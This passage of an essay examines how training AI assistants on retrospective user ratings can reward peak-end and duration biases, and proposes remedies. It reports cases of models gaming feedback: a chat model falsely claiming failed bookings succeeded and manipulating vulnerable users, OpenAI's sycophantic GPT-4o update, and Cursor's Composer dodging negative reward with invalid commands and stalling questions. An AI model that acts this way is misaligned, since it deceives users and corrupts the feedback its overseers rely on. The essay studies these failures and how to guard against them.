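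A plain sum of rewards can't represent a peak. A balloon ride might be the best moment of one holiday and the third best of another. For a customer whose ratings follow the peak-end rule, the ride adds a lot to the first holiday's rating and perhaps nothing to the second's. But if the reward depends only on the ride, it has to be the same for both holidays.

Early and colleagues' running memory, which they call a hidden state, solves this by summarising what has happened so far:

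$$G = \sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

Here $G$ is the rating of the whole trip, $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the planner did, and $h$ is the hidden state, which the function $\delta$ updates after each step. For a customer who follows the peak-end rule, the hidden state has to include the best day so far and the latest day. Together, these determine the rating the customer would leave if the trip ended that night. The reward for a day is the change it makes to that rating.

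Suppose a trip has four days of quality 2, 8, 3 and 5. The customer would rate the trip 2 after the first day, 8 after the second, 5.5 after the third and 6.5 after the fourth. The rewards for the four days are therefore 2, 6, −2.5 and 1, which add up to the final rating of 6.5. The third day was pleasant, and better than the first, but its reward is negative because it changed the trip's latest day from an 8 to a 3.

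The model can learn the peak-end rule from ratings without anyone programming it in. Early and colleagues used a long short-term memory network, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a stored set of numbers at each step. They tried two ways of getting step rewards from it. In the first, they trained the network to predict the rating of the whole sequence and used the change in the prediction from one step to the next as the step's reward, as in the four-day example. In the second, the network produced a reward at every step, and they trained it to make the rewards add up to the ratings. The second way usually gave more accurate step rewards, especially when the part of the network that produced them also received the current step directly as input.

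During training, the agent receives the hidden state along with each reward. A holiday planner would therefore have a record on day six of whether the trip had already had its high point, and could use it to decide when to save money.

### Tests without customers

Early and colleagues tested the method on synthetic labels because experiments with people are expensive. They wrote the scoring rules, none of which was a peak-end rule, and had a program apply them.

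In four of the five tasks, an agent moves around a square to reach a treasure whose value or position depends on something the agent's current location doesn't show. For example, the treasure may become valuable only after a certain time, or be worth more to an agent that has spent longer at a charging point. In the fifth task, a simulated spacecraft has to land, stay on the pad for 50 time steps, then take off and hover. On most tasks, models with a memory predicted the total scores far better than a plain sum did. When the agent had to fetch a key first, the plain sum's average squared error was 7.8, compared with less than 0.5 for each of the three models with a memory.

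In the spacecraft task, the model that best predicted the total scores gave poor rewards for individual steps. Agents trained on those rewards learned to land but almost never learned to hover, while agents trained on the best step rewards learned to do both.

To imitate human error, Early and colleagues swapped some of the labels at random. They usually had to swap at least 30% before their best model did as badly as the plain sum did with perfect labels. This result is encouraging, but random mistakes tend to cancel out over many customers, whereas the peak-end rule would push most ratings in the same direction.

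Later work has used human judgments. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, had people compare pairs of clips of simulated robots. Their model gives each step a reward and a weight, partly because people are so sensitive to remarkable moments. In maze tasks, agents trained with this model scored 49 on average, compared with 24 for a model with a memory like Early and colleagues' and 20 for a plain sum. With robot arms, the three averages were 75, 69 and 73, so the advantage was smaller and simply adding a memory did not always help. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) comes closer to star ratings, since people sorted robot behaviour into rating categories. Its method did better than an earlier rating-based one even though participants' ratings varied a lot. In both studies, people judged a robot's performance rather than something they had lived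 through.

### What the planner would buy

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner has a budget of 250 for a ten-day holiday. A day of quality $q$ costs $q^2$, so making a day twice as good costs four times as much. (The same sums apply to a chat of ten turns, with effort or computing time in place of money.)

A planner that maximises total experience spends the same on every day. Ten days of quality 5 cost 25 each, which uses up the budget and gives a total of 50. Moving money from one day to another would lower the total, because the better a day already is, the more it costs to improve.

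A planner that maximises the average of the peak and the end does best by spending the whole budget on the last day, which then counts as both. That day has a quality of $\sqrt{250}$, or about 15.8, and the other nine have a quality of zero. Compared with the even plan, the rating rises from 5 to 15.8, while the total quality falls from 50 to 15.8.

Customers probably don't rate holidays this crudely. In the 2022 meta-analysis, the plain average predicted ratings about as well as the peak and end did. Suppose, then, that a rating is a mixture of the two:

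$$\text{rating} = (1-w)\,\bar{q} + w\,\frac{q_{\text{peak}} + q_{\text{end}}}{2}$$

If $w$ is one half, an extra point of quality adds 0.05 to the rating on any of the first nine days and 0.55 on the last day, which is eleven times as much. Since the cost of improving a day rises in proportion to how good it already is, the plan with the highest rating makes the last day eleven times as good as each of the others. The last day has a quality of about 15.3 and the others about 1.4 each, for a total of 27.7. The planner therefore gives up nearly half of the total quality it could have achieved, even though the plain average makes up half of the rating.

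| What the planner maximises | Each of the first nine days | Last day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, or plain average | 5.0 | 5.0 | 50 |
| 90% average, 10% peak-end | 4.3 | 9.1 | 47.9 |
| 75% average, 25% peak-end | 3.0 | 13.0 | 40 |
| Half average, half peak-end | 1.4 | 15.3 | 27.7 |
| Peak-end only | 0 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Average of the worst and last days | 1.7 | 15.0 | 30 |

A small weight on the peak and end lowers total quality only slightly over ten days. It can lower it more over a longer experience, because each ordinary moment counts for less in the average while the ending counts for just as much. In a chat of 100 turns with a budget of 2,500, an even plan again gives every turn a quality of 5. With a 10% weight on the peak and end, the best-rated plan makes the last turn about twelve times as good as the others, and its total quality is 29% lower than the even plan's.

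These figures assume that a planner can keep making a day better by spending more on it. If no day can be better than 10, the half-and-half planner spends 100 on the last day and spreads the remaining 150 over the other nine, for a total of 46.7. The same limit almost eliminates the loss in the 100-turn chat. The damage therefore depends on how much of the budget can go towards improving the ending. A holiday planner can spend a lot on a private island, but a chat assistant's goodbye takes little effort and can hardly be improved after the first two sentences. In a chat, the harm is more likely to come from something other than a shortage of effort. For instance, Meta's heart-trained models said goodbye to people who still wanted to talk.

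The last row of the table comes from a rule that fits real journeys. For *Which Moments Matter?*, Bosch, Ihme and Bohmann (2026) asked 349 people in three German cities to answer questions on their phones every five minutes while using public transport and again when they arrived. Over 2,576 trips, a combination of the worst rating and the last one predicted the overall rating better than the plain average, the usual peak-end rule or the last rating alone. Trip duration was by far the worst predictor. The results may overstate the importance of the end, because the final questionnaire repeated most of the questions from a few minutes earlier and one of its eight items usually asked about the end of the journey. The combination still predicted best when Bosch and colleagues replaced the last rating with the one before it.

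A planner that maximised ratings of this kind could not neglect the first nine days entirely, because the worst of them would affect the rating. It would make those nine days equally mediocre and still put 225 of the 250 into the last day.

### Good predictions, bad targets

A developer who checked the ratings before training the planner would probably find nothing wrong. Suppose existing holidays differ in quality with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the days within each holiday vary randomly around that holiday's level with a standard deviation of 1. Over ten days, a pure peak-end rating would correlate about .97 with average quality. A good guide and a comfortable hotel improve every day of a holiday, including the best and the last, so people who remember only those two days still give better holidays higher ratings.

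These ratings would be a reliable way to choose between existing holidays. But a planner can arrange new ones, and it looks for the arrangement with the highest rating. The highest-rated arrangements are lopsided and hardly ever occur in the data, so we can infer almost nothing about them from the correlation of .97.

Something similar happened with the hearts at Meta. Han and colleagues tested their reward model on ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of which they had trained directly to earn hearts. Its scores correlated .95 with how often users gave those versions hearts. Hearts also seemed to be a sign of satisfaction, since users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. When the team trained models to earn hearts, users gave more of them, as the reward model predicted, but the training also weakened the link between hearts and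 helpfulness. The average helpfulness score, which came from a separate model trained on expert judgments, fell from 1.53 to 1.46 with the low weight on hearts and to 1.28 with the high weight.

In other cases, the predictions go wrong. Video-streaming software chooses the picture quality for every few seconds of video, and the video stalls if the quality is too high for the connection. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Adaptive Video Streaming with Human Feedback*, trained such software on 43,200 ratings of whole viewing sessions. A neural network was right 75% of the time when predicting which of two sessions a viewer would rate higher, compared with 67% for a simple formula. Yet software trained on the network alone stalled too often. Even when the network scored the results, this software did 21% worse than software trained on the formula.

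Huang and colleagues found that the network sometimes gave a higher score when stalls got longer, which no viewer would do. The formula was less accurate on average but never made that mistake. To fix the problem, they began training with the formula and gradually switched to the network. Their result shows that a more accurate predictor of ratings can be worse to train on than a cruder one. It isn't a clear case of software exploiting a flawed score, because software that had done so should have scored well on it.

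### No reward for saving time

Duration neglect creates a separate problem. Suppose an assistant can correct a mistake in a hotel booking in either three turns or ten. Each turn before the last is mildly annoying, at −1, and the correction feels like +3. The total is +1 for the short chat and −6 for the long one. But the correction is both the most intense moment and the last one in each chat, so under the peak-end rule the two chats get the same rating.

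Training on such ratings doesn't reward an assistant for being quick and may even reward it for being slow. If seven more turns of searching would raise the final moment from 3 to 3.5, the rating would go up, however annoying the search. A sum of the user's moment-by-moment experience would count those seven turns against the half-point gain.

Even a plain average gives the wrong incentive when the planner can choose the length of an experience. One day of quality 15.8 has a higher average than ten days of quality 5, so a planner that maximised the average would choose the one-day trip. Customers would presumably object, since duration is more likely to affect a rating when it is far from what people expected. But they might not notice if the planner cut a two-week trip to twelve days and spent the savings on making those days better.

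Ratings of streamed video show signs of duration neglect. According to *Towards Perceptually Optimized End-to-end Adaptive Video Streaming* (2018), longer stalls lowered viewers' ratings, but the effect may have weakened once stalling exceeded four seconds. Training on those ratings would reward software for preventing short stalls, but less for keeping a long stall from getting longer.

Developers can restore the incentive to keep conversations short. *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators* (2021) describes a common practice in training assistants for tasks such as bookings: rewarding success at the end and subtracting a small penalty for every turn. This works well when people just want to get something done. But the penalty is the same for a useful question as for a pointless apology, and it would worsen the problem in a model that already ends conversations too soon, as Meta's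 did.

### What models have learned from user approval

The closest example of a misbehaving travel agent comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chat model on approval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user asked the assistant to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to disapprove if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

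In another setting, users asked for support with problems such as a temptation to take drugs. When only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from information about them and encouraged them while behaving normally with everyone else. A developer who sampled a few conversations would probably have missed this, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect it. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

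Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated users to give feedback that a model could exploit, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people do. It does show that a model can quickly learn to exploit such weaknesses in training, even if it starts out well-behaved. They list short-sightedness as one weakness, since users approve of an answer before they find out what it leads to. The traveller with no ticket, for example, would give a very different rating at the airport. This is a different problem from the peak-end rule.

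In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI thinks this reward probably contributed to the flattery, but it had made several changes at once and can't say how much.

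In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that people later regret. But if OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction by asking people, it will be collecting retrospective ratings, which are subject to memory distortions.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a more recent case. The software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions, producing a new version as often as every five hours. The team had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then got no negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since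 it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating easier to catch, because they are trying to get things done and will complain. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model. That seems right for code that doesn't work, but it is less reassuring about distorted memories, since a customer who has forgotten the dull days won't complain about them. Jackson and colleagues expect future versions to work for hours at a time, with users judging the complete outcome. Even if that judgment is a good guide to the code, it may be a poor guide to what the afternoon was like.

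Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a system trained on retrospective ratings of whole experiences learned to improve endings at the expense of the rest. Meta's experiment with hearts comes closest, but users gave the hearts to single messages. Tartan's goodbye came at the end of rated conversations, but people wrote it, so the system did not learn it from the ratings.

Video streaming would be a good place to run the experiment. A limited connection is much like the holiday budget, the software records the quality of every few seconds, and viewers already rate whole sessions. Their ratings also seem to depend on endings. *Assessing the Quality-of-Experience of Adaptive Bitrate Video Streaming* (2020) compared reactions to videos that began badly and videos that ended badly, and found that the ending had the stronger influence on 60% of viewers. Researchers could train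 one system on ratings given after each session and another on ratings given during it, then compare where in the video each system puts the best picture.

They would need an untrained system for comparison, because a good ending doesn't prove that a system has learned to produce one for the sake of the rating. Streamed videos, for example, tend to end well anyway, because by the last minutes the software has usually downloaded enough in advance to keep playing through a bad connection. *Towards Perceptually Optimized End-to-end Adaptive Video Streaming* suggests that this made viewers more forgiving when they gave their ratings.

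### With the bias or without it

In a footnote, Early and colleagues ask whether, once a model has learned how customers' ratings depart from their experience, the planner should maximise the ratings with that bias or without it. They leave the question to people with more relevant expertise. Keeping the bias makes the planner favour the peak and the ending, while removing it returns the planner to treating every moment equally. Early and colleagues add that the reward model has to represent the bias in either case, because otherwise the distortion is hidden in the step rewards.

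One argument for keeping the bias is that the rating is the customer's own judgment, and a developer who adjusts it replaces that judgment with a theory about it. Customers also keep the memory after the holiday ends, and philosophers and psychologists still disagree about whether lived or remembered experience matters more.

Remembered experience also affects what people do next. Bosch and colleagues advise transport operators to concentrate on the worst moments and the ends of journeys, since travellers who remember a journey fondly may be more willing to leave the car at home. Fewer car trips would benefit other people too, although the study didn't measure anyone's later choices. Fixing the worst moment also improves the journey by any standard, so it is easier to defend than planning a lavish last day.

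It is also hard to tell a bias from a preference. Early and colleagues point out that the hidden state could represent a person's mood, a preference for a certain order of events, or a distortion of memory, and that the mathematics is the same for all three. Some people save the best restaurant for the last night because they enjoy looking forward to it. A planner that mistook this preference for a bias and corrected their ratings would take away something they wanted.

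One argument for removing the bias is that few customers shown both itineraries beforehand would choose nine days of quality 1.4 and one of 15.3 over ten days of quality 5. Participants in the pain studies likewise chose differently from written profiles than from memory. There is no obvious reason to trust customers' judgment after the trip over the judgment they would make with the whole plan in front of them.

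Other people also rely on star ratings. Someone who reads that a tour has 4.9 stars expects the whole holiday to be good, not just the last day. If planners learn to raise ratings by focusing on the last day, the ratings become less useful to everyone who reads them, including travel companies that want to know which holidays are good.

Giving patients a better memory of a colonoscopy had a medical purpose, but a holiday company that does the same for its customers mostly gains repeat business. After withdrawing an update over flattery, OpenAI wrote of user feedback that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". The same applies to a developer who knows that ratings leave out most of the holiday.

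Removing the bias therefore seems the better default, at least for a planner that spends the customer's own money. The main objection is that some customers want a grand finale, but the planner can ask them before they book and tell them what they would give up on the other days.

It is harder to see how a developer would remove the bias in practice, because that requires knowing how good each day was, and a rating of the whole trip doesn't show that. The same number of stars could come from a trip whose last day was wonderful but counted no more than any other day, or from one whose last day was ordinary but counted for a great deal.

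Kim and colleagues' model is close to what is needed, because it learns a reward and a weight for each step and then trains the agent on the rewards without the weights. But the model predicts people's choices between clips using only each reward multiplied by its weight. A high reward with a low weight can fit the choices as well as a low reward with a high weight, so how the model separates the two depends largely on how the researchers designed it. To check that separation against a real holiday, a developer would need some record of how the customer felt each day.

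## Training on hindsight, and ratings that rely less on memory

Immediate ratings of an assistant's advice can't reflect how the advice turned out, and ratings given a month later rely on memory. Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by having a language model simulate the advice's consequences before they collect the rating. A model trained this way gave shoppers much better advice. But the people who tested it had almost nothing to forget, so the experiment doesn't show that hindsight feedback is free of memory distortions. Other methods rely less on memory, but most of them cost more or leave something out.

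### Rating the television instead of the promise

Liang and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. Their main test is an online shop where each customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer sees three options but not their features, and has to ask a chatbot, which has access to all the features.

In ordinary training, the customer rates the chatbot as soon as the conversation ends. In the hindsight version, the customer first decides what to buy, and a world model, which predicts what happens next, shows whether the product meets the requirement. The customer then rates the service. At this stage, one large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer, the rater and the world, with no human participants. It supplied 10,000 comparisons for training much smaller chatbots.

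A false claim can raise the customer's hopes, but it can't change the simulated television, because the world model's input doesn't include what the chatbot said. The world model may be wrong about the outcome, but the chatbot can't bias those errors in its own favour. The method therefore doesn't need a very good world model. When the small model behind the chatbot also simulated the outcomes, the results were only slightly worse.

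The team measured how well customers did with a score they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. In one simulated test, ordinary training produced nearly perfect satisfaction (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1) but a true utility of −0.71. Hindsight training lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18.

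### Two hundred shoppers

The team then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people, each of whom went through one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants picked questions from a short menu, read replies prepared in advance, decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, while non-buyers learned nothing new. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the team used to calculate the regret rate.

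| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People could not tell the two chatbots apart before they learned the outcome. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, their satisfaction at that point had no detectable relationship with how good the purchase was. The difference in true utility is the best evidence for the method, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

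The second ratings are much weaker evidence about hindsight in ordinary life. Half the participants finished the study in under five minutes. Participants learned one fact about an imaginary purchase, rather than spending a month with the television or a fortnight on a holiday. Asking them to rate the same service again just after giving them a new fact also made it fairly obvious that the fact should count. Choice-supportive bias had little opportunity to affect the ratings, since it depends on people being unsure of details they once knew.

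The team also reports a failure. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the three options had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. This purchase still scores 0.81 by the team's formula. The customer had no reason to complain, because in the simulation they learned nothing about the options they had turned down. Showing raters the facts about all three options would expose the omission, but real customers rarely learn that much.

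### A theorem about raters who make random mistakes

Liang and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Suppose a rater compares two courses of events, A and B, after seeing $N$ steps of what followed. The chance that the rater prefers A then lies within the range

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(R_A - R_B \pm \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}\right)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve that reward models use to turn a difference in scores into a probability, and $\beta$ is how reliably the rater picks the better option. $R_A$ and $R_B$ are sums of the rewards at each step, which lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The last term is the most the unseen future could change the comparison. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, this margin is 9 when $N$ is zero, 1.1 after 20 steps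 and 0.05 after 50, so a rater with enough hindsight chooses almost as if they had seen everything.

The proof assumes a "Boltzmann-rational" rater, who usually picks the option with the higher sum and makes random mistakes, mostly when the sums are close. People who follow the peak-end rule do not compare sums. Someone who has seen every moment of the discomfort series 2-5-8 and 2-5-8-4 has complete hindsight and may still judge the longer one to be milder. For such a rater, a larger $N$ removes the uncertainty about what happened but does not change how they weight the moments. The discounting in the theorem also gives the last step the least weight, which is the opposite of an end effect.

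The team also defines the user's utility as what happens after the conversation, so half an hour of wrong answers does not lower it if the purchase is good. That definition is reasonable for a shop but not for a holiday, where the experience is most of what the customer pays for.

One advantage of simulation over waiting is that the outcome arrives within seconds, before any irritation has faded or the customer has grown attached to the purchase. A holiday planner could also use simulation, provided that the world model described the trip day by day. If the model instead summarised the trip as a relaxing break with an unforgettable last night, the rater would be judging an account that already left out the dull days.

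### Asking during the experience

The most direct way to avoid memory errors is to ask people how they feel in the moment. In *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics Derived From Ecological Momentary Assessments, Daily Diaries*, Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues (2020) had 90 Americans aged 50 or over answer questions on their phones six times a day for a week, with eight minutes to start answering after each beep. Researchers often treat this method as the gold standard, but it is expensive and burdens participants.

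A developer with many users can reduce the burden on each one by asking for only one rating, at a random moment. The six momentary ratings in the long spreadsheet chat average −1.67. If thousands of people had that chat and each rated one random five-minute stretch, their average multiplied by the chat's length, which the log already records as thirty minutes, would come to about −50. That is the same total as if everyone had rated every stretch. But the estimate fails if people's feelings affect whether they answer, and a user who closes the window in disgust is unlikely to leave a rating.

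Predicting ratings would be cheaper than collecting them, but it doesn't work well yet. The best evaluator that Wang and colleagues built predicted ratings of single replies only slightly better than reusing a score from the same user's history (a correlation of .36 against .33). Much of its success may therefore come from information about how generously each user rates. The team recommends using the evaluator to screen new models before testing them with people, not to replace those tests.

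Momentary ratings also make a flawed training target. They miss the outcome, as the shoppers' first ratings did, and adding them up rewards longer interactions whenever the moments are pleasant. A companion app could raise its score by keeping a lonely person talking for another hour at +1, even if they would have enjoyed dinner with a friend more. A developer could fix this by setting zero at how the user would feel doing whatever they would otherwise be doing, rather than at neutral feeling, but has little idea what that alternative is.

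### Reconstructing the day

The Day Reconstruction Method asks people about their experiences a day later but helps them remember. Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004) describe the procedure in *The Day Reconstruction Method (DRM)*. Participants first write a diary of the previous day as a series of episodes, like scenes in a film, most of them lasting between 15 minutes and two hours. They name each episode, record when it started and ended, and note what happened and how they felt. The diary stays private so that they can be frank.

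They then open a second envelope, which contains questions about where they were during each episode, what they were doing and who they were with. They also rate how strongly they felt each of twelve feelings, including "happy", "frustrated/annoyed" and "impatient for it to end", on a scale from 0 to 6. The questions are kept separate because people who knew them in advance might choose their episodes with the questions in mind. Since every episode has a length, researchers can weight the feelings by time, and participants never have to judge the day as a whole.

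The first published study, *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004), reports that the answers of 909 employed women closely matched established results from momentary ratings. Schneider and colleagues later compared the methods in the same people. Reconstructed averages for happiness and sadness correlated at least .74 with averages from the other methods, but the correlations for how much feelings varied were between .38 and .54. Some of that difference is unrelated to memory, because participants reconstructed only one of the seven days. The weaker results for variation still matter because detecting engineered endings requires data on how feelings rose and fell.

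People's general beliefs may also affect how they reconstruct a day. The meta-analysis *Just how miserable is work?* found that when people are asked in real time, they report slightly more positive feelings at work than outside it, though the difference of 0.09 standard deviations could be due to chance. In studies that use day reconstruction, people report clearly fewer positive feelings at work, by 0.33 standard deviations. Perhaps people fill gaps in their memory of yesterday with the belief that work is unpleasant, much as students seem to have filled gaps in their memory of spring break. But the two sets of studies covered different people, and the difference between their results was statistically significant only after the researchers removed an outlier.

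The full questionnaire takes 45 to 75 minutes, which is too long for most purposes. *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience* describes a shortened version that researchers used with 47,222 adults in seven countries. Cobb and Gross say in *Assessing Users’ Momentary Experience with the Experience Sampling Method* that, in software testing, asking people questions the next day should disrupt them less than interrupting them to ask.

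With a chat assistant, the log can do most of the diary's work. The company could show the spreadsheet user three episodes: five minutes in which the assistant misread the question, twenty minutes of failed fixes and apologies, and five minutes in which it found the help page. If the user rated them −1, −3 and +3, weighting by time would give

$$(-1 \times 5) + (-3 \times 20) + (3 \times 5) = -50$$

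which is exactly the total from the six momentary ratings. Three taps would take the user a few seconds. How closely real users' answers would match their feelings at the time is an open question, and whoever divides the chat into episodes has some influence over the answer. A company should not leave that job to the assistant under review.

### Showing people the record

Memory is only part of the problem, since people also weigh moments oddly when they have a written record of every one. Presenting the record differently can help. In *Duration neglect by numbers*, Liersch and McKenzie (2009) repeated Varey and Kahneman's experiment, in which people judged strangers' discomfort from lists of numbers such as 2-5-8, but gave about a third of their 113 students bar charts instead. Every chart had room for ten bars, enough for the longest episode of fifty minutes, so a short episode left most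 of the chart blank.

Judgments barely changed with duration when people were given the lists, but with the charts they rose by roughly ten points out of 100 between the 15-minute and the 35-minute episodes, going by the paper's averages. Someone who added up the discomfort perfectly would have raised them by 20 points, about twice as much as people did with the charts.

The blank space seems to matter most, because people judge how much of the chart the bars fill. On a full-width chart, the bars for 2-5-8 fill 15 of 100 squares and those for 2-5-8-4 fill 19. If the chart ends when the episode does, they fill 15 of 30 and 19 of 40, or 50% and 48%, so the longer episode looks milder again. In a second experiment with 120 students, charts that ended with the episode brought back much of the duration neglect.

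Liersch and McKenzie also worked out which rule best fitted each student's judgments. The table shows the percentage of students who fitted each one.

| What students saw | Adding | Averaging | Peak and end | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of numbers | 5% | 59% | 19% | 16% |
| List with blank lines up to fifty minutes | 8% | 29% | 58% | 5% |
| Full-width chart | 37% | 21% | 34% | 8% |
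| Full-width chart, second experiment | 33% | 28% | 38% | 3% |
| Chart that stops with the episode | 13% | 44% | 33% | 10% |

About a third of the students still followed the peak and the end with a full-width chart in front of them, so the charts made length count but didn't stop some students from giving the ending extra weight. The first row also changes how to read the original experiment, because a minority who follow the peak-end rule can make a whole group appear to follow it. The students' average judgments fitted the rule almost as well as they fitted plain averaging (correlations of .84 and .87), even though three times as many individual students were averaging. Without the 19% who followed the peak and the end, the correlation with the peak-end rule fell to .63 and the correlation with averaging rose to .95.

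These students were judging other people's discomfort, and nobody has shown that a chart would correct people's judgments of their own experiences. Drawing the chart also requires momentary ratings, and a developer who has those can add them up instead. A chart is more useful when the developer wants the user's own judgment, including anything a sum leaves out, but doesn't want the user to forget how long the experience lasted.

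An easier way to get raters to consider duration is to tell them how long similar experiences usually take. *Duration sensitivity depends on stimulus familiarity* (2009) proposes that people ignore duration when they judge an experience on its own because they have nothing to compare it with, and that they take it into account for familiar kinds of experience. Few people know how long a spreadsheet error should take to fix, so a rating box could show them: "This took 30 minutes. Similar problems usually take 10."

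### Questions with checkable answers

A company could also ask users whether the spreadsheet formula works instead of how satisfied they were. The answer hardly depends on memory, because the user can open the spreadsheet and look. For some tasks, the company can check the outcome itself, such as whether the booking exists or whether the customer returned the television.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared five conditions in an experiment where 2,012 people chose a book. People who chose through a chat were slightly more satisfied, but most of the differences in satisfaction between conditions could have been due to chance. A company that looked only at overall satisfaction would have trouble telling which customers an assistant had steered.

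*Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small language model that learns during use from what users say to it. A second model checks whether the user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, hedging, "settling", silence and thanks for the effort do not count. Only a clear verdict gets a score: 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 if one part missed what the user asked for and 0 for wrong. A message such as "Thanks for being so patient, have a lovely evening!" would get no score, so an assistant trained on these scores would gain nothing from it.

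However, these scores reflect only the result. Both spreadsheet chats ended with a working formula, so both would get 100, although one of them wasted half an hour. Checkable questions can also be too narrow. For example, the customer with the $950 dishwasher would truthfully confirm that its racks were adjustable. A developer can partly make up for these problems by asking more questions and taking the time from the log, but an assistant can learn to satisfy each added measure in some unintended way.

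### Estimating the bias

A developer can measure the bias in ratings and correct for it, rather than try to avoid it. This requires a sample of people who rated both the individual moments and the whole experience, so that the developer can estimate how much each moment affects the overall rating. Final ratings alone are not enough, even if the reward model can represent the peak-end rule.

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) shows how to do something similar without interrupting anyone. The researchers scored how positive each participant's messages to a chatbot were, and compared each score with that of their first response to the topic. They averaged the middle messages so that long conversations would not dominate the results. The change in a person's happiness depended most on the first comparison (a weight of 2.20), then on the last (0.97).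 The weight for the middle (0.55) could have been due to chance. These weights apply to how people felt after the chat, not to how they rated it, and polite people may write cheerful messages even when they are angry.

One set of weights won't suit every rater. If a third of raters follow the peak-end rule and the rest take a plain average, a single correction will be too weak for the first group and will add error to the second group's ratings. The estimated weights may also be wrong for the unusual endings that training produces.

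### Varying endings at random

A company can measure the effect of an ending directly with a randomised audit. It lets the assistant finish its work, then picks at random whether the assistant closes with a warm or a plain goodbye. Any difference in the average rating must come from the goodbye or from chance. The assignment should come as late as possible, as with the sealed envelopes in the colonoscopy trial, so that it cannot affect anything earlier in the chat.

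Such an audit is cheap for a company with many users. The number of ratings it needs in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ stars, is about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the ratings. It was about one star among the shoppers who had not yet learned the outcome. With that spread, detecting a difference of a tenth of a star takes about 1,600 ratings per group, which a popular assistant could collect in minutes. The same audit can vary when the rating box appears. Asking some users at once, some the next day and some a month later would show whether a goodbye's effect wears off with the good mood it produced.

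If a warm goodbye adds 0.2 stars, the company could subtract 0.2 from the rating of every chat that has one. But an assistant in training might then learn a different ending that raises ratings and that the audit never tested. It seems safer to ask for the rating before the goodbye, or to close every chat with the same sentence. Either change removes the reward for a warm goodbye, though an assistant could still learn to save its best material for the last message before the rating box appears.

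An audit of this kind measures how easily an ending can raise the company's ratings, but not whether the assistant has learned to use endings this way.

### Combining moments and outcomes

Momentary ratings capture the experience and miss what it led to, while questions about outcomes do the reverse. The simplest combination adds them:

$$\text{score} = V + \sum_{t=1}^{n} u_t\,\Delta t$$

The sum is total experience, and $V$ is the value of the outcome to the user once it is known, in the same units of points multiplied by minutes. To find $V$, the company could ask some users beforehand how long they would put up with an annoying chat to get their problem solved. Asking beforehand is better than asking afterwards because people who compare described options before the event usually take length into account. If the spreadsheet user would accept up to an hour at −2, the working formula is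 worth 120. The long chat then scores 120 − 50 = 70 and the curt one 120 − 20 = 100.

When two chats lead to the same outcome, the one that was more pleasant from moment to moment scores higher. If an assistant lies about a television and the customer has to return it, that outcome outweighs a few pleasant minutes of chat. The score gives the last minute no extra weight.

The two parts of the score can overlap. The +3 at the end of the spreadsheet chat was mostly relief at having the answer, and the answer also counts in $V$. Relief is a real feeling, so it belongs in the sum, but the question about $V$ should cover only what the working formula is worth from that point on. The score also leaves out any value in the memory itself. A developer who thinks that value matters could add a third term for it, which would at least require stating how large it is.

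A company would not need all this information about every chat. It could collect momentary ratings from a small random sample, check outcomes where that is easy, and train a reward model to predict the combined score. Retrospective ratings could still serve as a warning. If they rise while the combined score stays flat, the assistant has probably learned to make people remember chats as better than they were.

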